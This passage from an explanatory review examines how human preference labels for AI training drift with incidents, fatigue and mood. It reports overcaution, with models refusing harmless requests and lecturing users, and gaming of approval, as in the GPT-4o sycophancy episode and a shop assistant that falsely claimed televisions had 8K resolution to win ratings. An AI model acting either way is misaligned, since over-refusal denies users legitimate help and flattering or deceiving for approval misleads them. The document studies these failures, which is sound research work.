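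An exaggerated estimate can be closer to the truth than an uninformed one. If the real chance of a leak is one in 600, a shaken rater who says one in 500 is nearly right, while a calm one who still says one in 2,000 is too low by a factor of more than three. People in the airline experiment who had watched the model fail likewise had more accurate expectations, but they still made the worse choice. A preference label is a choice, so a developer can't assume that raters who know more about a failure will give better labels.

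The content of the labels is a better guide to whether raters have learned from an incident or are merely alarmed by it. Suppose a third answer to the receptionist opens with a long warning about patient privacy and then sends the list to the unconfirmed address. This answer sounds careful but would do nothing to prevent the leak in the news. Raters who have understood the failure should still prefer answer B and see little benefit in the warning, while those who are merely alarmed may reward it. If post-incident labels favour only the answers that would have prevented the failure, raters have probably learned from it, but if they favour anything that sounds cautious, the developer has reason to suspect that raters are giving the incident too much weight.

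## People who label data, asked more than once and under strain

If labels change in the week of a leak, a developer needs to know how much they would have changed in an ordinary week. Researchers have measured this by asking people to judge the same items again after a few days, and people often contradict themselves, especially when the choice is close. These changes have little effect on an average if similar numbers of people switch each way, but few of the studies report the direction. Some evidence links mood, tiredness and time of day to less accurate labelling, but there is hardly any on whether they change which of two answers people prefer. One detailed theory is that strain among raters changes what AI systems learn, but nobody has tested it.

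### The same question a few days later

In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), a study of how assistants should use what they remember about a user, people compared pairs of AI answers. Three days later, ten of them judged the same pairs again without seeing their earlier choices. They preferred the same answer both times in 68% of 75 comparisons. The margin of error is about 11 points either way, and probably more because only ten people made the comparisons. Preferences that participants had marked as slight were less consistent than strong ones, and the researchers left out the slight ones when they tested models.

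Agreement of 68% sounds close to the 50% that coin tosses would give, but raters don't have to be very erratic to produce it. Suppose that a rater picks their usual answer with probability q each time. The chance that they make the same choice on two occasions is

q² + (1 − q)²

which is 68% when q is 80%. A rater who picks the same answer four times in five will therefore seem to have changed their mind in almost a third of repeats.

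Keswani, Cousins and colleagues (2025), in *Moral Change or Noise?*, found similar instability in a much larger group. They asked people which of two invented patients should receive the only available kidney. The patients differed in up to eight respects, such as the years of life they would gain, the number of children who depended on them, their time on the waiting list and their past violent crimes. Each session contained 60 comparisons, and six pairs of patients came up twice in every session, with the layout shuffled so that people would not recognise them. Sessions were about 45 hours apart on average. The results cover only the 404 of 1,410 participants who gave valid answers in at least three sessions, so they may understate how inconsistent a less committed workforce would be.

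People departed from their own most common answer between 6% and 20% of the time, depending on the pair. By the formula above, departures of 6% correspond to 89% agreement between two occasions, and departures of 20% correspond to 68%, the same as for the AI answers. The most stable pairs were those in which seven features favoured one patient and only one favoured the other. People were also less consistent if they took many features into account. Keswani and colleagues conclude that the changes are more than random noise. The greater stability of clear choices doesn't establish this, because small random changes in someone's judgment would also flip a close call more easily than a clear one.

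An incident should also affect close calls most, so ordinary inconsistency is greatest where a developer would look for a shift. The direction of the changes helps to distinguish the incident's effect from that inconsistency. Suppose 100 raters label the clinic receptionist's request in two calm weeks, and the number who prefer to send the patient list at once is 60 each week. If 32 raters changed their answer, 16 must have switched each way. In the week of the leak, 32 raters might again change their answer, but with 26 switching towards holding the list back and six towards sending it, which leaves 40 who would send it. A developer who counted only the changed labels would see no difference between these cases, but a split of 26 to six would be very unlikely if the switches were random (it is about three and a half standard deviations from an even split).

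One small study reports which way labels changed when annotators saw the same item again. For *I would rather quit NLP than read another paper like this* (2026), two annotators labelled contrasts such as "rather than" in research papers, marking some of them as annoying. The researchers hid 80 repeated items in the task, and the annotators kept their label on 61 and 67 of them. One annotator switched to "annoying" three times and away from it four times. The other switched to it twice and never away from it. That second annotator also marked 5.6% of the contrasts from 2026 papers as annoying in the first batch and 10.0% in the second, labelled on a different day, but the rate did not rise within either batch.

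The researchers had analysed the first batch before the second began, so the early results may have influenced the annotator. The annotator's standard shifted enough to nearly double the share of "annoying" labels between the two batches, even though no incident occurred between them. One person's shift would barely affect the average in a large workforce, but a developer with a handful of expert raters could easily mistake it for an effect of the news.

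### When a changed answer is an improvement

Keswani and colleagues distinguish legitimate changes in moral preference, which come from experience, reflection or new values, from noise caused by tiredness, wandering attention or the time of day. In their view, an AI system should follow people's considered changes of mind and ignore the rest.

To find out which kind of change they were seeing, Keswani and colleagues estimated how much weight each person gave each feature in each session. Many people relied increasingly on the feature that mattered most to them. They may have worked out what they thought about kidney allocation, or they may have grown tired and looked for a way to save effort. Either would produce the same choices. The team therefore concludes that researchers can't tell from choices alone why someone changed, and need to collect people's reasons too.

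Labels collected after an incident have the same ambiguity. A rater who learned something from the leak and one who is just worn out by the news may pick the same answer, and the reward model learns the same thing from both.

Experience can change labels for the better. In *How Annotation Trains Annotators* (2026), people labelled techniques of social influence in the same texts before and after a long labelling task. On a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance, their agreement with their own earlier labels averaged only 0.44 (0.51 for experts and 0.39 for non-experts). The experts also came to agree slightly more with one another, while the non-experts did not. The researchers point out that perfect agreement with earlier labels would have ruled out any gain in competence.

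Raters can also come to agree more without having learned anything, though. For the *Creation of the Estonian Subjectivity Dataset* (2025), two annotators scored 250 texts a second time for how subjective they were. The two sets of second scores correlated more strongly with each other (0.68) than with the same annotators' first scores. But the researchers had chosen the texts partly by how far apart the first scores were, and extreme differences tend to shrink on a second measurement by chance alone. A developer who asks raters to reconsider only the labels that looked strangest after an incident would likewise see those labels move back toward normal, even if the raters' judgment had not recovered.

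The reasons raters give for their choices can also be unreliable. Wu (2026), in *Aligning to Illusions*, had 50 people choose between pairs of AI answers and then explain their choices. Four times each, the explanation page showed the answer they had rejected and labeled it as their choice. They noticed only 9% of these swaps. One person had chosen an answer that traced the name "morning star" to Venus. When shown the other answer, which claimed that Lucifer is a planet, this person praised it as specific and accurate.

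Some of the explanations still matched the original choice, and 40% of participants showed some awareness of the swaps, so people had not always lost track of their preferences. The experiment shows that raters can sincerely defend a label they didn't choose, though it doesn't show that the reasons people give for their real choices are false. If a developer asks someone why they favoured caution in the week of the leak, a fluent answer about patient privacy is weak evidence that concern for privacy decided the label.

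### Predicting people who change their minds

Inconsistent raters are harder for a model to learn from. Keswani and colleagues divided their participants at the median on two measures: how consistently they answered the repeated pairs, and how consistently they weighed the features from session to session. They classed 147 people as stable on both measures and 153 as unstable on both. When the researchers trained a separate Bradley-Terry model for each person, the error rate was 16 percentage points higher for the unstable group. A single language model trained on everyone's choices did worse overall, and its error rate was 5 points higher for the unstable group.

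Part of this gap follows from how the groups were defined. If someone gives different answers to the same question, no model that sees only the question can get them all right. The results over time are more informative. In three of the four sessions tested, models trained on one session of an unstable person's choices became less accurate as that person answered more questions, and the result for the other session was borderline. This suggests that a model can fit a person's judgments on a particular day but predict their later judgments less well, even if nothing dramatic happened in between.

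Keswani and colleagues note that some training methods handle drifting preferences by giving more weight to recent choices. This is sensible if people are gradually working out what they want. But if an incident has briefly alarmed them, this weighting would give the most weight to the labels a developer has most reason to doubt.

The time between sessions explained little of the instability. A person's weights matched less when the gap was longer, but the correlation was only −0.12. The study lasted little more than a week for most people, so it can't show how preferences drift over months. It does suggest that a few extra days make little difference in calm conditions, which makes a sudden change in many raters at once easier to notice. The participants were members of the public deciding about invented patients, and professionals may be more consistent.

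### Raters who contradict themselves about harm

Judgments of harm are the closest of these to the labels that a leak might change. Ghafouri and colleagues looked for contradictions in two existing datasets. In PRISM, people scored answers from AI systems, and in PluriHarms they scored how harmful a prompt was, from 0 to 100. The researchers paired very similar items that the same person had scored, and counted a pair as inconsistent if the scores differed by at least 15 points. They found inconsistent scores in 136 of 683 pairs in PRISM (20%) and 240 of 673 in PluriHarms (36%).

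Among the inconsistent pairs in PRISM, 44 repeated the prompt and answer exactly, yet their scores differed by an average of 35 points. One person scored "Hi there! How can I help you today?" at 10, 50 and 100. Ghafouri and colleagues judged that in 25 of the 44 cases the person had no real preference, and that in another 14 they had formed one on the spot. For example, someone scored a neutral answer about whether Kanye West is a good role model at 87 and later at 54, perhaps because it seemed balanced the first time and evasive the second. Because the researchers selected these 44 cases for their large differences, the cases illustrate inconsistency but don't show how common it is.

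The PluriHarms figures come from 100 people but only seven pairs of prompts. In three of the pairs, both prompts made the same request in different words, and a person's two ratings differed by more than 30 points in 17% of these comparisons. One person scored a request for help overriding a nuclear reactor's safety systems at 100 and a reworded version at 0. With so few pairs, one badly chosen pair could change the percentages considerably. The comparison also tests sensitivity to wording rather than to time.

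Raters who were more consistent than the median gave harm scores about 13 points higher than less consistent raters did. When Ghafouri and colleagues removed the highly inconsistent raters, the majority verdict on harmfulness flipped for 18.6% of prompts. They take this as evidence that inconsistency skews ratings towards leniency, and that averaging will not remove the skew.

Some of this could simply reflect where raters' scores fall on the scale. Someone who scores every prompt at 95 will never contradict themselves by 15 points, but someone who uses the middle of the scale could. Strict raters may therefore look more consistent, and removing inconsistent raters would then select for strictness. The flipped verdicts show that the choice of raters matters a great deal, but not that the remaining verdicts are more accurate.

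A developer who filters raters by consistency could therefore strengthen the shift in labels that follows an incident. If a leak led some raters to reject every answer that touches patient data, their labels would become more consistent than before. The developer would then keep them and remove colleagues who were still weighing each case.

Passing emotion might explain some of these contradictions, but neither Ghafouri and colleagues nor Keswani and colleagues measured it. Ghafouri and colleagues found that demographic, political and psychological traits explained little or none of the differences in consistency, which rules out an easy way of screening people in advance. Temporary states might explain some of the remaining differences, but so might the wording of the prompts or chance. Inattention could also contribute, although Ghafouri and colleagues report that the contradictions persist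 among people who passed attention checks. Those checks only partly rule it out, because someone can pass one early in a session and stop concentrating later.

### Mood, tiredness and the working day

Research on the mood of online workers predates preference labels for chatbots. Qiu, Gadiraju and Bozzon (2020), in *Just the Right Mood for HIT!*, asked 600 workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online jobs, to pick the picture that best showed their mood. The workers then looked up shop ratings, judged the tone of reviews, read distorted letters or identified animals in photographs. Workers in a pleasant mood produced work of over 20% higher quality and found the tasks less demanding. Earlier studies cited in the paper had also linked mood with workers' engagement and performance.

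The researchers did not assign moods at random, so the difference may have another cause. A worker who slept badly or had trouble with the task site might be both irritable and inaccurate. Only 23% of the workers, about 136 people, reported an unpleasant mood, which leaves about 11 for each combination of task and interface. Mood seemed to matter less for the easy picture tasks.

These tasks had correct answers, so the study shows who made more mistakes, but not which way a bad mood would tilt a preference. Mistakes alone have a limited effect on preference labels. Suppose that a share c of raters stop reading and choose at random. If 60% of attentive raters would send the patient list at once, the overall percentage becomes

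(1 − c) × 60 + c × 50

Suppose 60% of raters prefer the less cautious of two answers. If a fifth of raters instead chose at random, that share would fall to 58%, and if all of them did, it would fall only to 50%. Carelessness can't explain a drop from 60% to 40%, unless careless raters favour the cautious answer for some other reason, such as its length. When a majority reverses, a developer should look for something that pushes raters in one direction.

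Tiredness may build up over weeks. Abdulmumin, Matloga and colleagues (2026), in *Temporal Simultaneity Predicts Annotation Quality in Sentiment Corpora*, studied three students who labelled the sentiment of 3,565 tweets in Setswana, a language of southern Africa. The students' agreement scores imply that any two of them gave the same label to about 94% of tweets in the first batch and 68% in the seventh. Most disagreements were over whether a tweet was negative or neutral. The average run of identical labels also grew, from about 1.4 or 1.5 in training to between 1.7 and 1.9 in the last batches, which the researchers interpret as a sign that the students were working on autopilot.

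Nobody measured how tired the students were. Longer runs could also mean that the later batches contained more tweets of one kind. Working speed was not related to agreement, although tired people might rush or slow down. The largest drop, between the fourth and fifth batches, came when tests and assignment deadlines clustered at the end of the university quarter. Abdulmumin and colleagues suggest that this pressure made the students spread their work over more days. This is a plausible account of a shared outside event affecting labels, but it rests on matching dates.

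The strongest pattern in the data involved timing. When all three students labelled a tweet within a minute of one another, pairs of them agreed about 98% of the time. When more than a day separated the first label from the last, they agreed about 72% of the time. People may judge more alike when they work at the same time, but the gaps were also shortest in the early batches, when agreement was high anyway. Students who labelled the same tweet within a minute may also have been sitting together, and they could have talked even though the software hid their labels from each other. High agreement among raters in one office therefore doesn't prove that nothing has influenced them.

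Changes can also occur within a single day. Mou, Wynn and Nalisnick (2026), in *Learning to Defer under Expert Drift*, examined a public dataset in which people sorted small photographs into ten categories. They found nine people who had passed the attention checks but were more than 10 percentage points less accurate in the second half of their session than in the first. The researchers were looking for such people, so the finding doesn't show how common these declines are.

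Mou and colleagues also cite a study of 197 radiologists reading breast scans. The radiologists wrongly flagged 17% of healthy scans in the early morning and 28% in the late morning, a shift towards caution. A developer who compares labels from before and after a leak would therefore need to check that the raters worked similar hours in both periods.

Some of the most hopeful results on managing tired raters come from simulations. Mou and colleagues built a system that uses a human expert's recent record to learn when to ask the expert and when to rely on its own answer. Most of their tests used simulated experts, whose accuracy rose and fell along curves taken from real annotators or from an exaggerated version of the changes found in a study of radiologists over a working week. In the simulation of one annotator, the method raised the system's accuracy from 90.4% to 93.7%. A smaller test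 using three annotators' real answers gave similar gains, although one of the three could have been due to chance.

Mortágua (2025), in *Improving Annotator Selection in Active Learning*, tested a program that assigns each labelling job to whoever is likely to do it best, given their mood, fatigue and past accuracy. It led to fewer errors than a method that ignored mood and fatigue. But all the annotators were simulated, and Mortágua had built the effects of mood and fatigue into them. The result shows that such a program could exploit these effects if they exist, but it doesn't measure how large they are in real people. Both systems also depend on knowing when a label is wrong, and there is no answer key for the receptionist's request.

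### The rater-state hypothesis

Studies so far have not settled whether strain changes what raters prefer as well as how accurately they work. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk propose that it does. In their rater-state hypothesis, people who label under prolonged distress come to reward answers that acknowledge feelings at once, validate them unconditionally, mirror the user's emotion and delay practical advice. For example, a distressed patient might write to an assistant because a leak has exposed her diagnosis. One answer mostly tells her that her anger is justified, while another briefly expresses sympathy and explains how to complain to the regulator. The hypothesis predicts that strained raters will favour the first answer more than they would if rested.

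Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk describe two ways strain could affect the labels. In the carry-over pathway, people who spend some shifts labelling violent or abusive material for safety systems are still affected by it when they later compare chatbot answers. This would require the same people to do both jobs, and companies rarely publish who does what. If it happens, a rater's preferences should depend on their previous assignments, with a delay. In the direct-exposure pathway, the comparisons themselves cause distress because some prompts concern suicide, abuse or violence. Preferences should then change within a session as a rater sees more of these prompts.

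Journalists and researchers have documented serious strain among content moderators, including heavy workloads, repeated exposure to disturbing material and little support. There is much less evidence about people who compare chatbot answers, as Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk acknowledge. They make five predictions.

| Prediction | Evidence needed |
|---|---|
| The longer raters work with distressing content, the more they prefer unconditional validation | Raters' labels and work histories, which companies hold |
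| A model's validating style is strongest on prompts about trauma and loneliness, and weakest on neutral questions | Answers from the model |
| Models trained with different raters under different conditions differ most on distressing prompts | Answers from several models, and details of who labelled for them |
| When users are distressed, affected models validate much more than they redirect to advice or help | Answers from affected and unaffected models |
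| On borderline safety prompts, affected models offer support more often than they refuse | Answers from affected and unaffected models |

Only the first prediction concerns raters directly. The other four concern the finished models, whose style has many possible causes. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk list several alternatives to their explanation. A company may have made its model warm on purpose. Features such as voice may make a model seem more emotional, or users may read feelings into it that its answers don't express. Instructions added after training may also change how it responds to people in distress.

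Comparing warmth across subjects does less to separate strain from a general drive towards warmth than it seems to. Extra warmth on distressing prompts would favour the strain hypothesis only if a company aiming for a friendly model would make it about equally warmer on every subject. But a sensible company might well want more warmth for a grieving user than for someone asking about train times, so deliberate design could produce the result in the second prediction even with calm raters. The first prediction could also fail for a reason unrelated to the main idea, since people who see distressing material for months may become numb to it and value validation less.

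Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk propose an audit that outsiders could carry out. It uses 200 prompts, 50 each about trauma, loneliness, neutral matters and borderline safety questions, and collects at least five answers to each prompt from every model. Software then measures features such as how early an answer acknowledges the user's feelings, the ratio of validating to redirecting sentences, and how often the model refuses. For comparison, auditors would collect human replies to the trauma and loneliness prompts from online support forums. Replies on such forums tend to be very validating themselves, so they recommend a second comparison with replies closer to clinical standards.

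A planned pilot would try the measurements on three versions of one openly available model, saved at successive stages of its training. It would collect five answers to each prompt, for a total of 3,000. The pilot would check whether the software measures these features reliably and whether they differ between kinds of prompt as predicted. It could not show that strained raters caused any effect it found, partly because another AI model judged the comparisons used in one training stage. A negative result would not refute the hypothesis, because the pilot would cover only this family of models.

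The hypothesis remains untested. A direct test would randomly assign raters to calm or mildly stressful conditions and have them label the same pairs. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk suggest such a study and note that it would need ethical review because it could retraumatise people. A company that sends prompts to raters at random could learn something without distressing anyone by comparing labels from raters who happened to see many disturbing prompts with labels from those who saw few.

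Their hypothesis concerns months of strain, but its two pathways also suggest what to look for after a leak. If news from outside work affects raters, labels about private records should change around the day the story breaks, even among raters who have seen few prompts about the leak that week. If the prompts affect raters, the change should grow during a session as raters read more users' questions about the leak. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk accept that their explanation loses support if the apparent drift disappears after accounting for changes in prompts, instructions and model versions.

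The two accounts of emotion also predict different labels. Fear of another leak should make raters favour the assistant that checks the doctor's address. Prolonged strain should make them favour the one that comforts the distressed patient at length, which may not be the more cautious choice. A developer who measured only caution or only warmth could therefore miss one of these effects.

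## What chatbot developers have done: instant ratings and labels gathered after incidents

A model can learn to validate people too much even if its raters are under no strain. In April 2025, OpenAI added users' instant ratings of ChatGPT's answers to its training, and the updated model flattered people and encouraged their anger. Later research suggests that people may think less of such answers once they see the consequences, but mainly if they realise something went wrong. Developers have also collected experts' labels while lawsuits over users' deaths were in the news, but have not published the comparisons that would show whether the news affected those labels.

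### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) is the fuller of the company's two accounts. ChatGPT's training combines several reward signals, which score answers on qualities such as correctness, safety and whether users like them. OpenAI decides how much each signal counts. Its April update to GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's default model, added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings of answers. The update also changed the model's memory of users and added fresher data.

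OpenAI began releasing the update on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. The new model was sycophantic, or excessively agreeable. Besides flattering people, it validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. By Sunday, OpenAI knew that the model was not behaving as intended. The company changed the model's standing instructions that night, and on Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

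OpenAI thinks that each change looked beneficial alone, but that together they weakened the main reward signal, which had been holding sycophancy in check. A simple formula shows how this could happen. Suppose that an answer's total score is

R = (1 − w) · m + w · u

where m is its score on the main signal, u is its score on the thumbs signal, and w is the weight of the thumbs signal. If a flattering answer scores 1 point lower than a frank one on m and 2 points higher on u, it wins whenever w is above one third. At a weight of 0.3, training favours the frank answer, and at 0.4 it favours the flattering one. These numbers are invented, since OpenAI has not published its own. The formula suggests that a shift in labels after an incident could also go unnoticed until an unrelated change removed whatever was offsetting it.

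OpenAI had tested the update before releasing it. Its automated test results generally looked good, but none of the tests it used to approve releases measured sycophancy. It also ran an A/B test, which gives the new model to a small number of users and compares their reactions with other people's, and those users seemed to like it. Some expert testers said the model felt slightly off, but OpenAI released it because of the users' reaction, which it later called "the wrong call". The A/B test relied partly on the same quick approval as the new reward signal, so it was unlikely to reveal a fault that users enjoyed.

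In its first account, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI said it had focused too much on short-term feedback and would give much more weight to long-term satisfaction.

The episode shows that immediate approval can enter training, and it probably helped to change a model's behaviour. It does not test how people react to incidents, because the users were not responding to a shared event and OpenAI did not compare their ratings before and after one. Some users were probably in a hot state, such as someone furious with a colleague giving a thumbs-up to an answer that took their side, but OpenAI has not published how often this happened. It is also unclear how much of the sycophancy came from the thumbs signal, because OpenAI made several changes at once and called its explanation an early assessment.

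The episode also weakens one argument for the rater-state hypothesis, since ordinary users' approval can apparently make a model very validating even when no raters are under strain.

### When people reward agreement

*From Preference Data to Personalization* (2026) examined up to 50,000 examples from each of three sets of human comparisons, and found a preference for sycophantic answers only with particular combinations of claims, users and labelling instructions. Raters often preferred the more agreeable answer when agreement was appropriate, for example when the user's factual claim was correct.

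The effect of higher stakes also varied between datasets. In Chatbot Arena, where real users vote on answers, the preference for agreeable answers grew from 7.8% at low stakes to 16.3% at high stakes. In HH-RLHF, where paid workers acted as users, it shrank from 12.5% to 2.9%. In the third dataset, it stayed near zero. People may want agreement more when the problem is their own, but the datasets also differ in their instructions and in the models that wrote the answers.

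Meta has been more cautious about using instant reactions as a reward. In *CharacterFlywheel*, Nie, Guan and colleagues (2026) describe how the company trained the AI characters that people chat with on Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger. They found users' reactions noisy even after extensive filtering, so the main reward came from comparisons made by trained annotators. They also predicted whether a user would give a thumbs-up or continue the chat, but used those predictions only to select training examples.

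Even so, users' depth of engagement fell by 2.9% in a live test of version 12. A reward model based on users' conversations rated that version above its predecessor 70.7% of the time, while one based on internal testers' conversations did so 43.7% of the time. The team now treats a large disagreement between the two reward models as a warning. A developer could look for a similar disagreement between reward models trained on labels from before and after an incident.

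Such a disagreement would not prove that the incident was responsible, because Meta's ordinary batches of labels also differed a good deal. A reward model trained on labels up to September 2024 predicted 73% of annotators' choices in the September batch but only 57% in October's. With the October labels added, it predicted 72% of October's choices but only 56% of November's. A model trained on all the labels up to December predicted roughly 74% of the choices in all four batches, so the annotators had probably not reversed their preferences. More likely, each batch contained new kinds of comparison, since the chat models and the annotators' questions changed over time.

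### Ratings before and after people act

Anthropic, which makes the chatbot Claude, has studied how users rate advice that might harm them. Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026), in *Who's in Charge?*, used AI models to classify 1.5 million Claude conversations from a week in December 2025. They looked for conversations that could leave people with false beliefs, with moral judgments that were not really their own, or with actions that did not reflect their values. Severe cases of each kind appeared in fewer than one conversation in 1,000.

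To study approval, Sharma and colleagues took a separate sample of more than 500,000 conversations that users had rated with a thumbs-up or thumbs-down. They compared the share of thumbs-up ratings in risky conversations with the share in the whole sample. They also looked at conversations with signs that the harm had happened, such as a user saying they regretted sending a message Claude had written.

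| What the conversation could distort | Approval where there was a risk | Approval where there were signs of actual harm |
|---|---|---|
| Beliefs about reality | Above average | Above average |
| Moral judgments | Above average | Well below average |
| Actions | Above average | Well below average |

The first row shows that people do not always dislike bad advice after acting on it. Some users came to believe conspiracy theories that Claude had endorsed, and then cancelled subscriptions, ended relationships or confronted the supposed conspirators. Most of them still believed the theories, and conversations of this kind received more approval than average. Asking for a rating later will not help if the person has not discovered the mistake.

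The low ratings in the other two rows are also less informative than they look. The AI models often identified actual harm from expressions of regret, and someone who has just told Claude "it wasn't me" is unlikely to give it a thumbs-up. The study compared different conversations, so it does not show that anyone approved of an answer and later changed their mind.

Sharma and colleagues then tested whether a reward model would favour disempowering answers. They wrote 360 prompts designed to elicit them and collected 32 answers to each from Claude Sonnet 4.5. A reward model trained to favour helpful, honest and harmless answers picked the best from increasingly large groups. If it had favoured disempowering answers, their share among its picks should have risen as the groups grew, but it barely changed. This reward model therefore did not strongly reflect users' approval of risky conversations,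 but it did not reliably select against disempowering answers either. The prompts were artificial, and the AI model that classified the answers was sometimes inconsistent.

In a much smaller study, *Stayin' Aligned Over Time*, Gebreegziabher, Chen and colleagues (2026) did ask the same people twice. They gave eight people a browser extension for two weeks. After a participant talked with a chatbot about a subject such as travel or shopping, the extension prompted them to rate qualities including accuracy, relevance and trustworthiness. When it later detected a related event, such as an email confirming a booking, it prompted them to say whether they would now rate the conversation differently. The participants had 182 conversations and rated 71 of them a second time.

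Trust ratings changed, mostly downwards. Participants said they changed them because they had checked other sources or gone back over their options, rather than because time had passed. The statistical evidence is weak (p = 0.045). The extension asked about six qualities, and if the researchers tested each one, the chance of getting at least one statistically significant result by luck would be about 26%, assuming the tests were independent. Gebreegziabher and colleagues call the findings exploratory.

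### Judging with hindsight

Developers can't usually wait months to learn how advice turned out, and it would be wrong to let people come to harm in order to collect better labels. Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *RLHS*, proposed simulating the consequences instead. Their method, reinforcement learning from hindsight simulation, adds two steps before the rating:

1. A real or simulated user talks to the assistant and makes a decision, such as buying a television.
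2. A separate AI model, called the world model, simulates what happens next, for example that the television lacks the resolution the user needed.
3. The rater sees this outcome and then judges the conversation.
4. The developer trains the assistant on these judgments in the usual way.

The argument for the method compares two estimates of how much a conversation benefits the user. If U is the eventual benefit and E is an average over possible outcomes, then

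immediate value = E[U, given what the rater believes after the conversation]

hindsight value = E[U, given outcomes simulated without the assistant's claims]

An assistant can increase the immediate value by making the rater too optimistic, but it can increase the hindsight value only by leading the user to a better decision. Even if the world model is inaccurate, misleading the rater about the product does not increase the hindsight value, because the assistant's claims do not affect the simulated outcome.

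Liang and colleagues tested this in an imaginary shop. The assistant knew the price and features of three products, and the user had to ask about them. A large language model stood in for the users and supplied the training labels, with 10,000 comparisons for each setting. With immediate ratings, satisfaction rose during training while the real benefit to users fell. One of these assistants learned to claim that televisions had the 8K resolution the user required when none did, while an assistant trained with hindsight said that none had it.

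The researchers then recruited 200 people to shop with one of two finished assistants. Each participant rated the conversation straight after deciding whether to buy. Buyers then learned whether the item met their requirement, and everyone gave a second rating. Buyers could then return the item, and the researchers counted a return as regret. They scored real benefit as 0 for buying nothing and −1 for buying an unsuitable product. For a suitable product, the score was the lowest price of any suitable product divided by the price paid.

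| | Assistant trained on immediate ratings | Assistant trained on hindsight ratings |
|---|---|---|
| Satisfaction straight after deciding (1 to 5) | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Satisfaction after learning the outcome (1 to 5) | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| Real benefit (−1 to 1) | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Regret rate | 64% | 23% |

With about 100 people using each assistant, the difference of 0.05 in immediate ratings is about a third of its standard error, too small to tell the assistants apart. The difference in ratings after people learned the outcome is more than five times its standard error. An A/B test based on instant approval, like the one OpenAI ran on GPT-4o, would have suggested that the assistants were equally good.

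The experiment favours hindsight because the shoppers had a precise requirement and no real money at stake. Both assistants it compares learned from a language model's judgments, so it does not show how human labels would change if raters saw outcomes before labelling.

In the week of a leak, hindsight could correct raters who exaggerate the danger, because they no longer have to guess what will happen. But it works poorly for rare disasters. Suppose the clinic's assistant sends the patient list at once, and this causes a leak one time in 2,000. In the other 1,999 simulations, raters see the list arrive safely and prefer the quick answer. The Bradley-Terry formula would then score that answer higher by ln(1,999), or about 7.6, which is a very large gap.

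The gap would be the same whether raters thought a leak was 1,000 or 100,000 times as bad as the delay, because a preference label records only which answer a rater preferred, not by how much. Yet sending the list at once is the better choice if a leak is 1,000 times as bad and the worse one if it is 100,000 times as bad. To avoid this problem, a developer could tell raters how often each outcome occurs as well as showing them an example. The developer would also have to present the rare leak carefully, since a vivid simulation could alarm raters just as a news story would.

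### Clinicians' labels after the lawsuits

In August 2025, the parents of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old who had died by suicide, sued OpenAI over his conversations with ChatGPT. A week later, OpenAI's *Building more helpful ChatGPT experiences for everyone* (2025) set out a 120-day plan that included improving responses to people in distress, with expert advice. OpenAI said this work was already under way. It updated ChatGPT's default model on 3 October, according to OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* (2025).

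*Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations*, which OpenAI published on 27 October 2025, describes how more than 170 psychiatrists, psychologists and primary care doctors helped the company improve the chatbot over the preceding months. Some wrote ideal answers to difficult prompts, and some rated the safety of answers from different models. OpenAI also wrote detailed guides to good and bad answers, and had outside experts review its definitions and policies.

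Psychiatrists and psychologists compared more than 1,800 answers from the updated GPT-5 and earlier models. Automated tests measured how often answers followed the guides in deliberately difficult conversations.

| Subject of the conversation | Reduction in undesired answers compared with GPT-4o, rated by clinicians | Answers that followed the guides in automated tests, before and after the update |
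|---|---|---|
| Psychosis, mania and similar emergencies | 39% | 27% to 92% |
| Self-harm and suicide | 52% | 77% to 91% |
| Emotional reliance on AI | 42% | 50% to 97% |

The clinicians' ratings are more independent evidence of improvement than the automated tests, which measured how closely the model followed OpenAI's own guides. But clinicians from the same network had also written ideal answers, so the raters may have favoured a model that resembled their own advice.

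Clinicians gave the same verdict on an answer 71% to 77% of the time. Under the earlier formula for repeated labels, this is about the agreement expected if each clinician gave the usual verdict 82% to 87% of the time. Clinicians disagreed often enough that a rater's state could have affected the verdicts, but the agreement rate can't show whether it did. If the lawsuits had made every clinician more cautious, they might have agreed more often.

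These are probably the best-documented labels that a developer has gathered during a public controversy about its own chatbot, but they do not show whether the controversy changed anyone's judgment. OpenAI did not report the clinicians' emotions or compare their ratings with ratings of the same answers from a calmer time. It also did not say that a particular death had prompted the work. In a separate update on its mental health work, OpenAI asked people to reserve judgment about the court cases and said it was continuing to train ChatGPT with clinicians' help.

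New guides could also have changed the clinicians' labels, perhaps with good reason. A developer could have the clinicians label some of the same answers under both the old and new guides, to separate the guides' effect from a change in the clinicians themselves.

### Caution that developers later relaxed

By early 2026, OpenAI had decided that GPT-5.2 Instant was too cautious. In *GPT‑5.3 Instant* (2026), published in March, it said users had complained that the older model refused questions it could safely answer and sometimes sounded preachy, especially on sensitive topics. When someone asked for help calculating an arrow's path over a long distance, GPT-5.2 Instant began with a long explanation of what it would not do. The new model asked for the details it needed and started on the calculation. OpenAI also cut back on phrases such as "Stop. Take a breath."

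OpenAI's *GPT-5.3 Instant System Card* (2026), which reports the new model's safety tests, shows a possible drawback. On average, GPT-5.3 Instant did worse than GPT-5.2 Instant but better than GPT-5.1 Instant on tests for prohibited content. On self-harm, it did worse than GPT-5.2 Instant in both standard tests and new simulations of long conversations. OpenAI saw no increase in undesirable answers about self-harm when it tried the model with real users, and said it would investigate the discrepancy. Conversations about self-harm are rare, so a trial with users could easily miss a small increase.

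The lawsuits were followed by a more cautious model and then a relaxation. One would expect this if alarm had pushed OpenAI too far and then faded, but OpenAI does not attribute GPT-5.2 Instant's caution to the lawsuits, clinicians' labels or anyone's emotions.

A model can also become too cautious and recover without a public incident. Before Meta released its AI characters in July 2024, versions 5 and 6 refused more than 30% of harmless requests in internal conversations. By version 15, the rate had fallen to about 20% in internal conversations, and from over 20% to under 5% in users' conversations. Nie and colleagues attribute the earlier peak to excessive safety training, and the recovery to monitoring these refusals and correcting them in later rounds of training. They mention no incident.

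User complaints are also an uneven guide to how far a developer should relax a model, because people notice an unnecessary refusal at once but seldom learn that a warning prevented harm. The receptionist who has to confirm an address every day can complain about the delay, but the patients don't know that the check kept their diagnoses private.

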